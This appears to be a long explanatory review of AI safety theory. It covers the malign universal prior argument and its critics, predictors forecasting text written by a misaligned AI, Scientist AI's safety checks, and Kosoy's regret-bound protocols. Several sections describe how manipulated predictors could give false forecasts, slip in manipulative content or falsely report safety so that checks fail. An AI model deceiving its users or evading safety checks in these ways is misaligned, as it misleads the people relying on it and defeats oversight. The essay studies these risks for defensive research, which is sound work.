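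The inference depends on whether the agent should be surprised by its position. The wizards wouldn't be, since they cast a spell to summon an adviser and one appeared. A predictor whose hypotheses described the world from the outside, with the predictor as one object in it, could reason the same way. Kosoy therefore thinks a robust defence probably has to abandon cartesian hypotheses. The review describes this informally and leaves the mathematics for later. One obstacle is that a real AI could never simulate the universes exactly, so it would have to reason about hypotheses too large for it to compute.

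### The same argument without Solomonoff's prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, counts simulations instead of considering program lengths. In his example, people have built an oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. An alien civilisation demands territory, and the people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, the people would win the war and be glad they had fought it.

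The oracle considers that some civilisations may run millions of low-compute simulations of an oracle at exactly this kind of moment. If so, it is probably in one of them. The simulators probably want to influence real oracles that reason this way, and the oracle estimates that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. In a simulation, they would show it the president approving after a surrender and disapproving after a war. It therefore predicts that surrendering will turn out better. That prediction is false in the real world, but people hand over the territory before they find out.

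In this argument, the simulations have influence because there are so many of them, not because any hypothesis gets an unfair advantage from its length. In Solomonoff's version, one simulation may be enough if it occurs at a place with a short description. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same, and thinks the predictor needs only reasonable guesses about which civilisations exist. If that is right, the fact that nobody can compute the universal prior offers little protection.

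Matolcsi blames the failure partly on a difference in viewpoint. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to mislead an oracle. This is a good argument from the farmer's viewpoint, because the farmer has direct evidence of existing, but the oracle has only a report of the farmer's words, which a simulation could easily supply.

Matolcsi argues that the larger mistake was to ask for probabilities when the decision depends on expected value, which also takes the stakes into account. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, but the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one. The oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, but the real case should still count a thousand times as much in the decision. People who act on the oracle's probabilities ignore this difference in stakes. The oracle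 can't easily correct for it, because it is trained only to predict observations and has no measure of the stakes.

The story depends on many assumptions about why anyone would run such simulations. In the comments, Matolcsi expresses low confidence in those assumptions, and the essay concludes that the argument probably has no practical importance in the near or medium term.

### An accurate forecast of a dangerous author

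*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes a separate danger that requires neither a false hypothesis nor a simulation. A predictor of future text may correctly predict text that a misaligned AI will write. If the research team asks for a document from a year when such an AI is doing the team's research, an accurate forecast reproduces the AI's work, and the team reads any hidden flaw or manipulative passage in it before anyone has built the AI.

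Asking a predictor for better work can make it more likely that the predicted author is a misaligned AI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned AI will be writing the team's documents by the date in question, and a 90 percent chance that people will. A document would contain a major breakthrough with probability 50 percent if the AI wrote it and 1 percent if people did. If the team asks for a document that contains a breakthrough, the probability that the misaligned AI wrote it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. The probability rises because the request excludes 99 percent of the futures in which people write the document but only half of those in which the AI does.

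Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that people could plausibly have done and describing circumstances in which a powerful AI is unlikely to exist. In the running example, a forecast one month ahead is safer than one ten years ahead, and a modest result is safer than a revolutionary one. These precautions limit how much the predictor can help the team.

They also rely on the predictor giving true answers. Before asking to see the text of the document, the team can ask how likely it is that an AI wrote it. This check is useful if the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight, but if a malign hypothesis has most of the weight, the answer may be false too.

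## Doubts about the malign prior argument

Christiano's manipulators must find people who rely on the universal prior, work out what data those people have seen, and choose the false forecast that would best serve their own aims. In 2024 nostalgebraist questioned whether anyone living inside a program could know enough to do this.

### Exploiting a prior that nobody can compute

No program can compute the universal prior, and the manipulators can compute only what a program can. They therefore can't calculate the prior's forecasts or simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. Nostalgebraist concludes that the people the manipulators study must be using some computable substitute. The manipulators' behaviour affects the universal prior, because their program is one of those the prior averages, but nobody has shown that their behaviour affects the substitute.

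A substitute for the universal prior that people would want to use would probably favour fast programs, because simulating a universe to predict one document takes too long. The manipulators' program is short but extremely slow, because it spends most of its computation simulating stars and galaxies that have nothing to do with the forecast. In nostalgebraist's view, the manipulators can reason about faster priors but can't influence them, and although they can influence the universal prior, they can't reason about it well enough to use that influence.

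Even if the substitute did run the manipulators' program, the manipulators would have trouble with timing. A full simulation of the people who use the substitute would include those people's computers, which would be running a copy of the manipulators. Suppose the manipulators need a thousand years to simulate one year of the copy's history. By the time the simulation shows someone reading the copy's output, the manipulators will have produced the same output long ago and will be unable to change it.

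Several people replied that the manipulators don't need an exact simulation. One gave the example of an expert who advises a government alongside nine others. The expert can guess which signals the government uses to decide whom to trust, and can exploit those signals without building a copy of it. The other nine can make the same guesses, but then the experts are competing to manipulate the government, and the most skilful may succeed.

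The manipulators could use general reasoning of this kind to work out which lies would be useful. They couldn't use it to work out the research team's 200 days of notes, which the malign hypothesis has to predict as well as the true one does. For that they would have to simulate the team's world. But they wouldn't have to simulate the universal prior if an ordinary good predictor could stand in for the team's predictor.

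Nostalgebraist doubts that such an approximation is harmless. An engineer who ignores the thin layer of slow air next to a wing will get the whole flight wrong, even though that layer is a tiny fraction of the air. Each approximate prior might also contain manipulators who use a cruder approximation, and nobody knows whether the errors stay small as this repeats. A defender of the argument replied that chess programs play quite well even if they assume that moves far ahead are random. The defender thought the approximation was probably harmless but wasn't extremely confident.

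The discussion also covered reflective oracles, which Christiano helped develop. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers randomly when any definite answer would make itself false. If the manipulators ask whether they will send a message and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers, the only consistent answer is a coin flip. If they do whatever the oracle predicts, several answers are consistent and nothing determines which one they get, as with the team's choice between approaches A and B.

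One participant concluded that the manipulators could send only noise. Another replied that if just two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages were consistent, the message would still carry 99 bits of information. Neither had a formal model of the situation, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Nostalgebraist also asks who the victims would be. If everyone in every computable universe uses a similar prior to work out where they are, every manipulator is also a potential victim. Manipulation uses resources and makes the prior less reliable for everyone, so people who reason alike would do better not to manipulate it. This argument fails if the victims reason differently from the manipulators. A predictor whose builders never considered manipulation would be easy to manipulate, and its builders might gain nothing from manipulating anyone else.

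The objection succeeds against the literal story, in which the manipulators study people who use the exact universal prior. One participant who thought nostalgebraist was basically right would rather call the hypothetical confused. Nobody can say who would want to influence these people's decisions until someone explains how they get access to an uncomputable prior, and in what approximate form. Any danger to the research team has to come from a predictor that a computer can run.

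### Limits on length and running time

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a version of the prior that a computer could run, given enough time. This version considers only programs exactly N bits long, weights them equally, and stops any program after T steps.

This prior still favours simple programs. If a program uses only its first K bits, 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ of the 2ᴺ possible strings encode it, and together they have weight 2⁻ᴷ. With N = 1,000, a program that needs 100 bits is encoded by 2⁹⁰⁰ strings, while one that needs 110 bits is encoded by 2⁸⁹⁰, or 1/1,024 as many. The usual guarantee on total loss still holds, but only relative to programs within the limits.

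The prior is now computable, but the gap nostalgebraist pointed out between the predictor's computation and the manipulator's remains. Running the predictor can take 2ᴺ × T steps, while a manipulator inside one of its programs has at most T. The manipulator still has to understand the predictor using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run it.

A realistic time limit would also exclude Christiano's manipulators, because simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation takes too long. But it would exclude the true program too, if that program derives the team's notes from the laws of physics. The remaining programs would all be shortcuts that predict the notes without simulating every atom.

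Another commenter suggested that the best shortcut might be a second learning algorithm, more efficient than the search that found it. This inner learner would have its own prior and possibly its own goals, and it could predict well until a false forecast would serve those goals. The person who proposed the limits replied that a general learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The commenter answered that describing even a moderately complex world can take more bits than describing a learner that figures it out from data.

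The reply holds for simple worlds, but the answer to it is right about complicated ones. Suppose a direct description of the team's world takes a million bits and the inner learner takes 10,000. The learner has more posterior weight than the direct description until its total loss is 990,000 bits greater. If the team asks its decisive question before then, most of the weight is on the learner. This calculation doesn't show that the learner would have goals, but the guarantee on total loss doesn't rule them out.

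A softer alternative to a time limit is to penalize running time, for example by subtracting one bit of weight each time the number of steps doubles. A malign program that takes 2¹⁵⁰ times as many steps as a rival then loses 150 bits relative to it, more than the malign program's 118-bit lead under the generous estimate. The penalty protects the team only if the rival is both fast and honest.

Results about the universal prior don't automatically apply to any of these substitutes, so a proof that the prior is malign or safe would not show that an approximation is too. A program can approach the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but no one can calculate how large the remaining error is. Neth also points out that if two people base the prior on different computers, their ideal forecasts converge as data accumulate, but the computable approximations they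 would actually use don't always converge.

### When the simulation hypothesis might be right

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument for a different reason. The universal prior is supposed to be a sound way of forming beliefs, so if it gives significant weight to the possibility that somebody is simulating the team's world and will interfere, the team should too. A predictor that reports this possibility would then be reporting a justified belief, not the result of an attack.

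Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed Wyeth's mind. People know that a predictor is part of the world it predicts, but the universal prior doesn't include this fact, so it assigns a low probability to the predictor's position. Wyeth compares this to a person who reasons that they were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist. Solomonoff's predictor would give this argument more weight than a person should.

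The probability that the prior gives to a simulation may therefore be partly justified and partly mistaken. Suppose the chance of a simulation is 1 percent given everything the team knows, and the missing knowledge multiplies the odds by 10,000. The predictor will then put the chance at 99 percent. The team should worry about the 1 percent, as Wyeth originally objected. The rest is an error, and anyone who knows that predictors make it could exploit it.

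Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because manipulation requires so many conditions to hold. The manipulators' universe must have simple laws that produce intelligent life without specifying what intelligence is. Abram Demski noted that this life probably has to arise early, because specifying a very late date takes extra bits. The inhabitants also need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they will never see. If several such civilisations exist, they may need to coordinate, because they could otherwise push the same forecast in different directions.

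The simulation hypothesis also loses weight as days pass without interference. If it predicts interference on one of 1,000 days, each equally likely, then after 900 ordinary days it has only a tenth of the weight it would have had without that prediction. The hypothesis would avoid most of this loss if the simulators interfered only at important moments and those moments had short descriptions. But Wyeth points out that moments with short descriptions must become rare as the record grows. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so in a record of a trillion moments, at most about two in a million can have one.

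Wei Dai, whose version of the argument Wyeth quotes, suggests that the simulators could keep their influence by ending each simulation soon after interfering and using the computing power to start another from an undisturbed copy of the team's world. Some simulations would then always have a history that matched the team's. Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must still specify when the interference happens, but accepts that the fear of simulators could affect forecasts for many years. The moment when the team asks its most important question might also be one of the easiest to describe.

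Some commenters think a better decision theory would solve the problem. An agent could refuse on principle to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Others reply that the agent would see a malign hypothesis as a belief about what will happen, not as a manipulator, and that it needs beliefs to decide anything. A pure predictor is in a worse position because it only reports forecasts and can't refuse anything. The team using it could refuse to act on a manipulated forecast, but only if they recognised the manipulation.

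### Hidden agendas in Scientist AI

The 2025 paper that first proposed Scientist AI gives two reasons to expect that hypotheses with hidden goals will get little weight, though it calls for more research on the threat. First, Scientist AI's prior favours theories with short descriptions, and adding an agent's goals to a theory takes extra bits. Ten bits of hidden agenda would reduce the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. Second, a theory altered to contain an agenda will probably predict the data less well.

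The argument from length works against a theory that somebody has altered, but Christiano's malign program isn't an altered copy of an honest one. The inhabitants' aims follow from the laws of their universe, much as chess openings follow from the rules of chess, so specifying those aims takes no extra bits. Only the programs' total lengths matter, and if the malign program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, it gets 1,024 times the prior weight.

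The argument from fit has a similar gap. A malign hypothesis can fit the data as well as the true one until it makes its first false forecast, and that one forecast may be enough to cause harm.

The paper's argument is stronger when it considers how much computation theories require. A network that estimates how well theories fit the data will make poor estimates for theories whose consequences are hard to compute, and will tend to underrate them. The paper predicts that such a system would use chemistry for large molecules, even though quantum physics is more general, because the quantum equations would take too much computation to apply. A theory whose predictions depend on the decisions of a simulated civilisation would require far more computation than either.

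This is a good reason to think that Christiano's original hypotheses would have negligible weight in a system built soon. But the protection comes from a limitation that the designers want to reduce. According to the same paper, with more computing power the system's answers will approach the exact posterior, which does not depend on how much computation a theory requires. Making the system more accurate could therefore remove the protection.

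In 2026 Bengio and colleagues returned to the subject. They ask for a neutral prior, such as one that favours short descriptions, and expect it to give little probability to the mechanisms needed for a difficult, harmful plan. Their guarantee does not cover a prior or dataset that someone has engineered so that the posterior steers people towards harm. Christiano's argument is that the universal prior, which also favours short descriptions, may favour manipulators even though nobody engineered it to do so. For that case, the guarantee relies on a separate assumption that the exact posterior is safe with the safety check in place.

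An appendix argues that a malicious explanation that dominated the posterior would be easy to notice, because people could ask the system to explain the data. This would work if the explanation described the malicious agent. But a theory that consists of simple laws would not state the agent's agenda, because the agenda follows from the laws, which is also why it takes no extra bits to specify. The answers to follow-up questions would also come mostly from the hypothesis that people were trying to investigate.

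The appendix also argues that a posterior that gave high probability to a malicious agent would predict the harm the agent would do, so the safety check would withhold the answer. But a malign hypothesis that makes false forecasts could also falsely predict safety. The team would then have to rely on whatever weight the true hypothesis still had.

Suppose that releasing a document would cause a disaster with probability 0.9. The true hypothesis predicts this, but the malign hypothesis predicts a probability of one in a million. If the system withholds the document, both hypotheses predict one in a million. The check blocks any answer that would raise the probability of disaster at least tenfold. If the malign program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, the true hypothesis has only about a thousandth of the weight, but this still raises the overall probability of disaster to about 0.0009,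 nearly 900 times the baseline, so the check blocks the document. The malign program would have to be about 17 bits shorter for the check to allow the release.

The check therefore gives protection when the two programs are close in length and the true hypothesis detects the danger, but it would be useless against a lead of 118 bits.

### The weight in real systems

One can accept Christiano's argument and still think it unimportant. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of ten posts, includes Charlie Steiner's 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

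The way current AI systems learn gives some support to this position. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network whose structure and size are fixed in advance, rather than comparing programs of different lengths. The network does a limited amount of computation for each word it predicts. Even a model that reasons at length before answering can't simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves, so Christiano's hypotheses, in their original form, can have no weight in such a system.

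A predictor could still reason about simulators without simulating them, as the oracle does in Matolcsi's version of the argument. People have guessed in blog posts who might run simulations and why, and a capable language model can do the same with little computation. So a limit on computing power doesn't rule out this version.

A predictor could be able to make the argument without letting it affect its forecasts. Training discourages a predictor from constantly suspecting interference. If it gave a 1 percent chance each day that simulators would disrupt events, and they never did, its log score would be about 14.5 bits worse over 1,000 days. But training gives much less evidence about a predictor that would suspect interference only when a question seemed decisive for the future of civilisation, because the training data contain few such questions.

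One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post expects that a system descended from language models would dismiss these hypotheses much as sensible people do. On this view, the danger arises only if someone builds a separate component to work out which universe the system is in, and the rest of the system acts on its answer without question. Few people are trying to build AI that way. The argument is plausible, but it relies on good judgement that nobody has specified or tested.

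No direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows how much weight neural networks give to malign hypotheses of this kind. Bengio and colleagues propose a related test. Researchers would compare networks with similar training losses and see whether features that affect training, such as the size of the gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. The test could show whether training tends to select dangerous networks, but it wouldn't measure how much weight a network gives to the idea that somebody is simulating it.

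A more direct experiment would ask a model the same forecasting question in two settings, one trivial and one in which the answer appears to decide something enormous. If the stakes couldn't affect the outcome, a shift in the forecast would be a warning sign, although it could have more ordinary causes. An unchanged forecast would be reassuring about that model, but less so about a later one that was better at working out what distant civilisations might want.

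## Kosoy's design with lower bounds on utility

Nobody can yet measure how much weight a trained predictor gives to malign hypotheses, but a designer could try to limit the harm they do, whatever their weight. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way to do this in the 2019 forum comment that also mentions corrupting predictions. Kosoy judges a predictor by the utility its predictions bring to people, and wants a regret bound, which is a limit on how much utility it can lose while it learns. The comment is only a few paragraphs long and does not prove such a bound.

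### Predictions as actions

Kosoy starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. In Kosoy's version, the only actions are predictions of future observations, and each prediction can change what the agent observes next. The agent never sees the rewards and doesn't know the rule that assigns them.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next prediction on the basis of past observations. Its utility is the total reward to expect if the agent follows it. The agent knows two things about utility:

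- (i) Always giving the null prediction secures an expected utility of at least some constant c.
- (ii) Suppose a policy π has expected utility u. If the agent's predictions are samples of the next n steps as they would go under π, the agent's expected utility is at least F(u, n).

Kosoy gives no formula for F but requires it to have a threshold. When u is low enough, F(u, n) is no higher than u, so nothing guarantees that the forecasts help. When u is high enough, F(u, n) exceeds u and the forecasts help, and the constant c has to lie in this range.

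In the running example, a step could be a week and n could be 4. Assumption (i) then describes a research team that does tolerably well without a predictor. Under assumption (ii), the team receives a weekly forecast of what its document might contain four weeks later if the agent gave only null predictions. This saves a competent team time, but a team that was fooling itself would receive its own mistakes four weeks early and might trust them more because a machine had predicted them. Paul Christiano's scheme, IDA, depends on a similar threshold, because some people must be able to keep improving through delegation.

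### Repeating the improvement

Kosoy's assumptions lead to a sequence of policies:

1. π₀ always gives the null prediction. Its utility is at least c.
2. π₁ samples the future under π₀, so it forecasts what an unaided team would do. Its utility is at least F(c, n).
3. π₂ samples the future under π₁, so it forecasts a team that is already reading π₁'s forecasts. Its utility is at least F(F(c, n), n).

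The last step requires that F never falls as u rises, a condition Kosoy leaves unstated. Without it, a lower bound on π₁'s utility would not imply a lower bound on π₂'s.

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from Kosoy:

F(u, n) = 1 + (u − 1)√n.

With n = 4, each round doubles the distance between the guaranteed utility and 1. If the unaided team secures 1.2, the guarantee rises to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. If the unaided team secures 0.8, the guarantee falls to 0.6 and then 0.2. The second team may do better than the assumptions guarantee, but the agent would do best to keep giving null predictions.

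Kosoy also suggests that, for high u, two rounds with forecasts n and m steps ahead should be worth about as much as one round with a forecast nm steps ahead. The illustration has this property exactly. Under π₁, the team gets the benefit of about four weeks' work every week, so in four weeks it gets the benefit of about 16 weeks' work, and π₂ forecasts the result. Three rounds are worth as much as one forecast 64 weeks ahead, and F(1.2, 64) is again 2.6.

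The gains cannot continue forever. The formula gives 4.2, 7.4 and 13.8 for the next three rounds, but 13.8 is impossible if the highest possible utility is 10. A realistic F has to flatten out at some unknown point.

### One bound for three kinds of harm

Regret counts lost utility whatever the cause, including losses from accurate forecasts as well as false ones. A proof that regret stays small would limit the harm from self-fulfilling forecasts, malign hypotheses and corrupting predictions without anyone having to detect them separately. Kosoy does not name the benchmark policy, but a natural choice is the best policy in the sequence, as carried out by an agent that already knows how the team behaves.

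The sequence also avoids the choice between self-consistent answers. π₁ forecasts what the team would do without a forecast, so the probabilities it should use don't depend on what it announces. Suppose the unaided team would choose approach A with probability 0.6. The agent samples a document to show, and with probability 0.6 that document is based on A. The team adopts the approach in the document with probability 0.95, so it chooses A with probability 0.59. Under π₂, that probability is about 0.58, so the forecasts barely change the team's inclination. If the agent always showed the most likely document instead, the probability would be 0.95.

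Under assumption (ii), an agent that gives self-consistent forecasts must have a utility u of at least F(u, n), because it samples the future under its own policy. In the illustration, this means that u ≥ 1 + 2(u − 1), which holds only if u is at most 1. Surprisingly, the agent would do worse than one that gave only null predictions, unless its utility was already so close to the maximum that F had flattened out.

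This gives the agent a reason to avoid self-consistent forecasts. But it also implies that no self-consistent predictor is moderately useful, which is a strong claim about people and could easily be false. The argument only needs assumption (ii) to hold for the policies in the sequence, so designers could avoid the claim by limiting the assumption to those policies.

Corrupting predictions are a different case, because an accurate sample can contain a manipulative message. Assumption (ii) deals with this partly by assuming that such messages are rare. Suppose a harmless forecast adds 0.4 to the team's utility, and a forecast with a manipulative message subtracts 10. If one forecast in a hundred contains such a message, the average gain is about 0.3, which is above the assumed minimum of 0.2. If one in forty does, the average gain is only 0.14, and the assumption is false. A regret bound that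 relies on the assumption would still be a correct theorem, but it wouldn't apply to the team.

### How accurate the forecasts must be

Assumption (ii) gives no guarantee for forecasts that are only approximately right. Kosoy expects the loss from such forecasts to grow with their total variation distance from correct samples, and calls this penalty quite harsh.

If the distance is δ, we can pair the agent's forecasts with correct samples so that the two texts differ with probability δ. If utility runs from 0 to 10, each mismatch lowers it by at most 10, so the error lowers utility by at most 10δ on average. The first round of the illustration raises utility by 0.2, from 1.2 to 1.4, so the agent needs a δ below 0.02 to be sure of keeping any of that gain.

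Errors can add up over the four weeks a forecast covers, so each week's error has to stay below 0.005. They can also add up across forecasts. If one bad forecast can lose the whole 10, a team that reads a new forecast every week for a year needs a total error below 0.02 across all 52 forecasts, or about 0.0004 for each.

The errors also carry over from one round to the next. Let δ be the total error of each policy's forecasts over the whole period. Each round doubles the distance above 1 and subtracts 10δ.

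| Total error δ in each round | Guarantee after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.02 cancels every gain, and a slightly larger one makes the sequence fall instead of rise. A stronger team could tolerate a larger error. If the unaided team secured 1.5, the threshold would be 0.05.

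This requirement is demanding. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance below 0.02 if the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by less than about 0.0012 bits. The usual bound for the universal prior is far too weak to guarantee this. If the true process has a complexity of a million bits, the forecaster could miss the 0.02 target on more than 800 million forecasts without violating the bound.

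The requirement also limits the weight of malign hypotheses. If a malign hypothesis would supply an entirely different document, the total variation distance is about equal to that hypothesis's share of the posterior. In the earlier example the share was two thirds, which could reduce the team's utility by as much as 6.7. To push the share below 0.02, the true hypothesis needs at least 49 times the malign one's weight. Under the universal prior, this means the malign program must be at least 5.6 bits longer than the true one. The dispute over program lengths therefore remains, but it becomes a question of whether the agent can meet a stated accuracy.

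Kosoy thinks this reflects a real weakness in at least some versions of IDA. An agent with no explicit model of utility cannot tell a harmless error from a disastrous one, so it has to avoid nearly all errors.

### Treating similar texts as similar

The total variation distance can be 1, the maximum, even when the team loses nothing. This happens if the forecasts are perfect except that they always have "hence" where the team would have written "so", because no forecast then exactly matches a document the team might write.

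Kosoy's proposed fix is to assume that similar texts have similar utilities. This requires a metric d, a rule that gives the distance between any two texts. Suppose distances run from 0 to 1, and the utilities of two texts never differ by more than 10 times the distance between them. Mathematicians call such a utility function Lipschitz. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance can then replace total variation distance. It measures how far, on average, probability has to move between texts to turn one distribution into the other. The expected loss is at most 10 times this distance.

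If swapping "hence" for "so" counts as a distance of 0.001, the loss from forecasts with the wrong word is at most 0.01 instead of 10. Total variation distance is the special case in which any two different texts have a distance of 1, however similar they are.

The repair reduces the penalty for harmless errors, so the agent can satisfy the bound without predicting the team's exact wording or style. It does not loosen the requirement on malign hypotheses. If a malign document is at distance 1 from anything the team would write and appears with probability 0.02, it adds 0.02 to the new distance, as it did to the old one. The true hypothesis still needs 49 times the malign one's weight.

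Kosoy leaves open where the metric would come from. Counting changed characters would not work, because deleting "not" from a safety instruction barely changes the text but greatly changes its utility. Kosoy suggests looking at how people rewrite texts without changing their meaning. Two texts might then be close if a person could turn one into the other through a few such rewrites.

Human rewriting would catch the missing "not", but a skilled attacker could write a harmful script that the team's reviewers accept as equivalent to a harmless one. The two scripts would be close under the metric but differ greatly in utility, so the Lipschitz assumption would fail in the case a malign hypothesis would exploit. A good metric therefore has to include some knowledge of what people value and how they can be deceived, which the design was meant not to need.

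*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) later relaxed the demand for exact predictions in another way, by letting the learner name several labels at once. Its answer counts as correct if at least one label is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows with the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the set of hypotheses. Such a learner doesn't have to guess which of several acceptable continuations will occur. But the theory counts all mistakes equally, including those that ruin the team.

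### A quantity the agent never sees

The agent cannot check either of the 2019 assumptions. If the designers believe the team's baseline is 1.2 and it is really 0.8, the agent sees the same documents as it would if they were right. It goes on producing forecasts of forecasts while the guarantee falls. The designers could test the assumptions themselves by comparing teams that have forecasts with teams that don't, but they would need a way to measure how well each team was doing. They would also have to extrapolate from the early policies to later ones, whose forecasts would be far more advanced than any they had tested.

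Some assumption about utility is unavoidable. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) shows this with an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. The agent considers two hypotheses, one in which the first action is rewarded and one in which the second is. Although it knows everything else about its world and can do nothing irreversible, it can't learn which action is better. If it chooses at random, it loses half the available reward forever.

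The example limits what a theorem about the 2019 design could establish. Two utility functions might both satisfy assumptions (i) and (ii) while favouring different research documents. No learner that sees only documents could match the best policy for both. A regret bound would therefore have to compare the agent's performance with the guaranteed levels, such as 1.4 or 1.8, rather than with the best a predictor could do for this team.

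Kosoy proves a regret bound for rewards that the agent can't see but can estimate by an experiment. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it weighs some. The learner in the proof samples a hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for a while, and then stops to run the experiment before sampling another. The regret includes the reward lost by running the experiments.

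The research team could use this result if it could estimate its own utility, for example through a panel of outside experts who judged its work. The theorem would require the judgement to be unbiased and to take a limited time on average. Both requirements are hard to meet when a flaw may take years to find. The theorem also assumes that every mistake can be reversed. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published four years after the comment, still listed a general theory of learning with hidden rewards as an open direction, and mentioned IDA only as a protocol that the finished theory might help to analyse.

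### Asking people how they are doing

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes another protocol that relies on reports from the user. It is based on what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle, that the AI should not make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user carried on alone. The null prediction has a similar role in the 2019 design, where working alone sets the minimum that the team can expect.

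In this protocol, the user has a task that will either succeed or fail. The user regularly reports how likely success and failure are by each future date, assuming no further help. The AI learns how the user tends to act. It then considers short courses of action that the user might have taken and picks one at random from those that lead to the most favorable reports, a method called quantilization. It repeats the process after the next report.

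Some actions improve the user's report without improving their prospects. A commenter on Kosoy's proposal gives the example of a user who eats a cannabis brownie and becomes wildly optimistic. The protocol limits this risk by staying close to what the user would do anyway. If the user would corrupt their own report with probability ε, and the AI picks from the best fraction φ of the user's possible actions, the probability of corruption is at most ε/φ. With ε at 0.1 percent and φ at 10 percent, the limit is 1 percent.

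That limit applies to one short course of action. Twenty in a row could carry a risk of up to 20 percent, so the risk of each one has to be very low. Another worry is that an AI could pursue its own long-term aims through a series of actions that each look human. Kosoy replies that each choice aims only at the user's next report. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) gives the same reply in different terms, saying that the protocol relies on the human as an oracle for expected utility.

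This partly fills the gap in the 2019 design, because the AI gets evidence about whether its help is working. But that evidence is only as reliable as the user's judgement. For example, a research team that has adopted approach B and cannot see that it leads to a dead end will report excellent prospects. Kosoy offers the protocol as an argument, not a proof, that safe improvement is feasible, and accepts that an AI following it may be less capable than one without such limits.

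### Forecasts of a policy that nobody is following

Even without the problem of utility, the agent has trouble learning to forecast correctly. π₁ forecasts what the team would write without help. But the team reads the forecast and does something else, so April's document doesn't show whether the forecast was correct. π₂ has the same problem, because it forecasts what the team would write after reading π₁'s forecasts, but the actual team reads π₂'s.

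The agent can collect evidence only by sometimes returning to an earlier policy. To test π₁'s forecasts, it has to make them privately and give null predictions for four weeks, much as the operators of a counterfactual oracle hide its answer during an erasure. To test π₂'s forecasts, it has to show the team π₁'s forecasts for four weeks.

The direct loss of utility may be modest. Suppose utility is an average over months, and the agent gives null predictions in a tenth of them. In the illustration, the average guarantee under π₁ falls from 1.4 to 1.38. If the agent follows π₂ instead, and spends a tenth of the months on null predictions and another tenth on π₁, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.7. These figures assume that each month is separate, but a team that gets a null prediction in May still remembers what it read in April. Assumption (i) covers an agent that has always given null predictions,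 but not one that switches to them after giving bad advice.

Random tests would also catch a malign hypothesis, provided that it cannot predict when they will occur. If the hypothesis has most of the weight and begins to make false forecasts, each one has a one-in-ten chance of being tested before anybody reads it. On average, the team would read nine false forecasts before a test exposed the hypothesis. A regret bound could allow for this finite loss over a long enough period. But if a single false forecast can do permanent damage, the agent would have to test 98 percent of its forecasts to keep the chance of harm at 2 percent, and the team would almost never receive a forecast.

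### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A regret bound normally depends on the learner's ability to recover from mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why with an example of two possible worlds. In the first, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, which is a state it cannot leave, and earns 0 forever. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so any learning method does badly in at least one of them.

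Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring the later effects of mistakes. Kosoy notes that methods designed for such episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. For the research team, a trap might be a script that gives an outsider lasting control of its computers.

Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some of its decisions to an advisor. The agent follows the best plan for a hypothesis sampled from its posterior. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis that still has appreciable weight implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor act instead and learns from what happens. Kosoy proves a regret bound for this method that holds even when there are traps, provided the advisor never enters one and has some minimum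 probability of choosing the best action. When the time horizon grows 16-fold, the bound on total regret grows only eightfold, and the number of decisions left to the advisor roughly doubles.

This is the missing kind of theorem, but it covers a different problem. It assumes a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and an agent that knows the reward function. The condition on the advisor is also hard to meet here, because the agent's actions are forecasts and the advisor would have to be a person who could sometimes write the right one. Nobody on the team can write April's document on 1 March without doing the month's work. If the agent could show only forecasts that a person might have written, it would lose most of its value.

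*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes another approach that seems closer to the 2019 design. The agent starts with a policy that the designers know is safe and uses what it learns to find other safe actions, which may reveal still more. An obvious starting policy is to always give the null prediction. But the agent would then see only how the team works unaided, not how the team would react to a document from its own future, so the agent might never discover that any forecast was safe to show. Kosoy also warns that, with a rich set of hypotheses, the agent can establish safety only approximately. In the illustration, an approximation is good enough only if the chance of a disastrous error is well below 2 percent.

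### A world that none of the hypotheses describes

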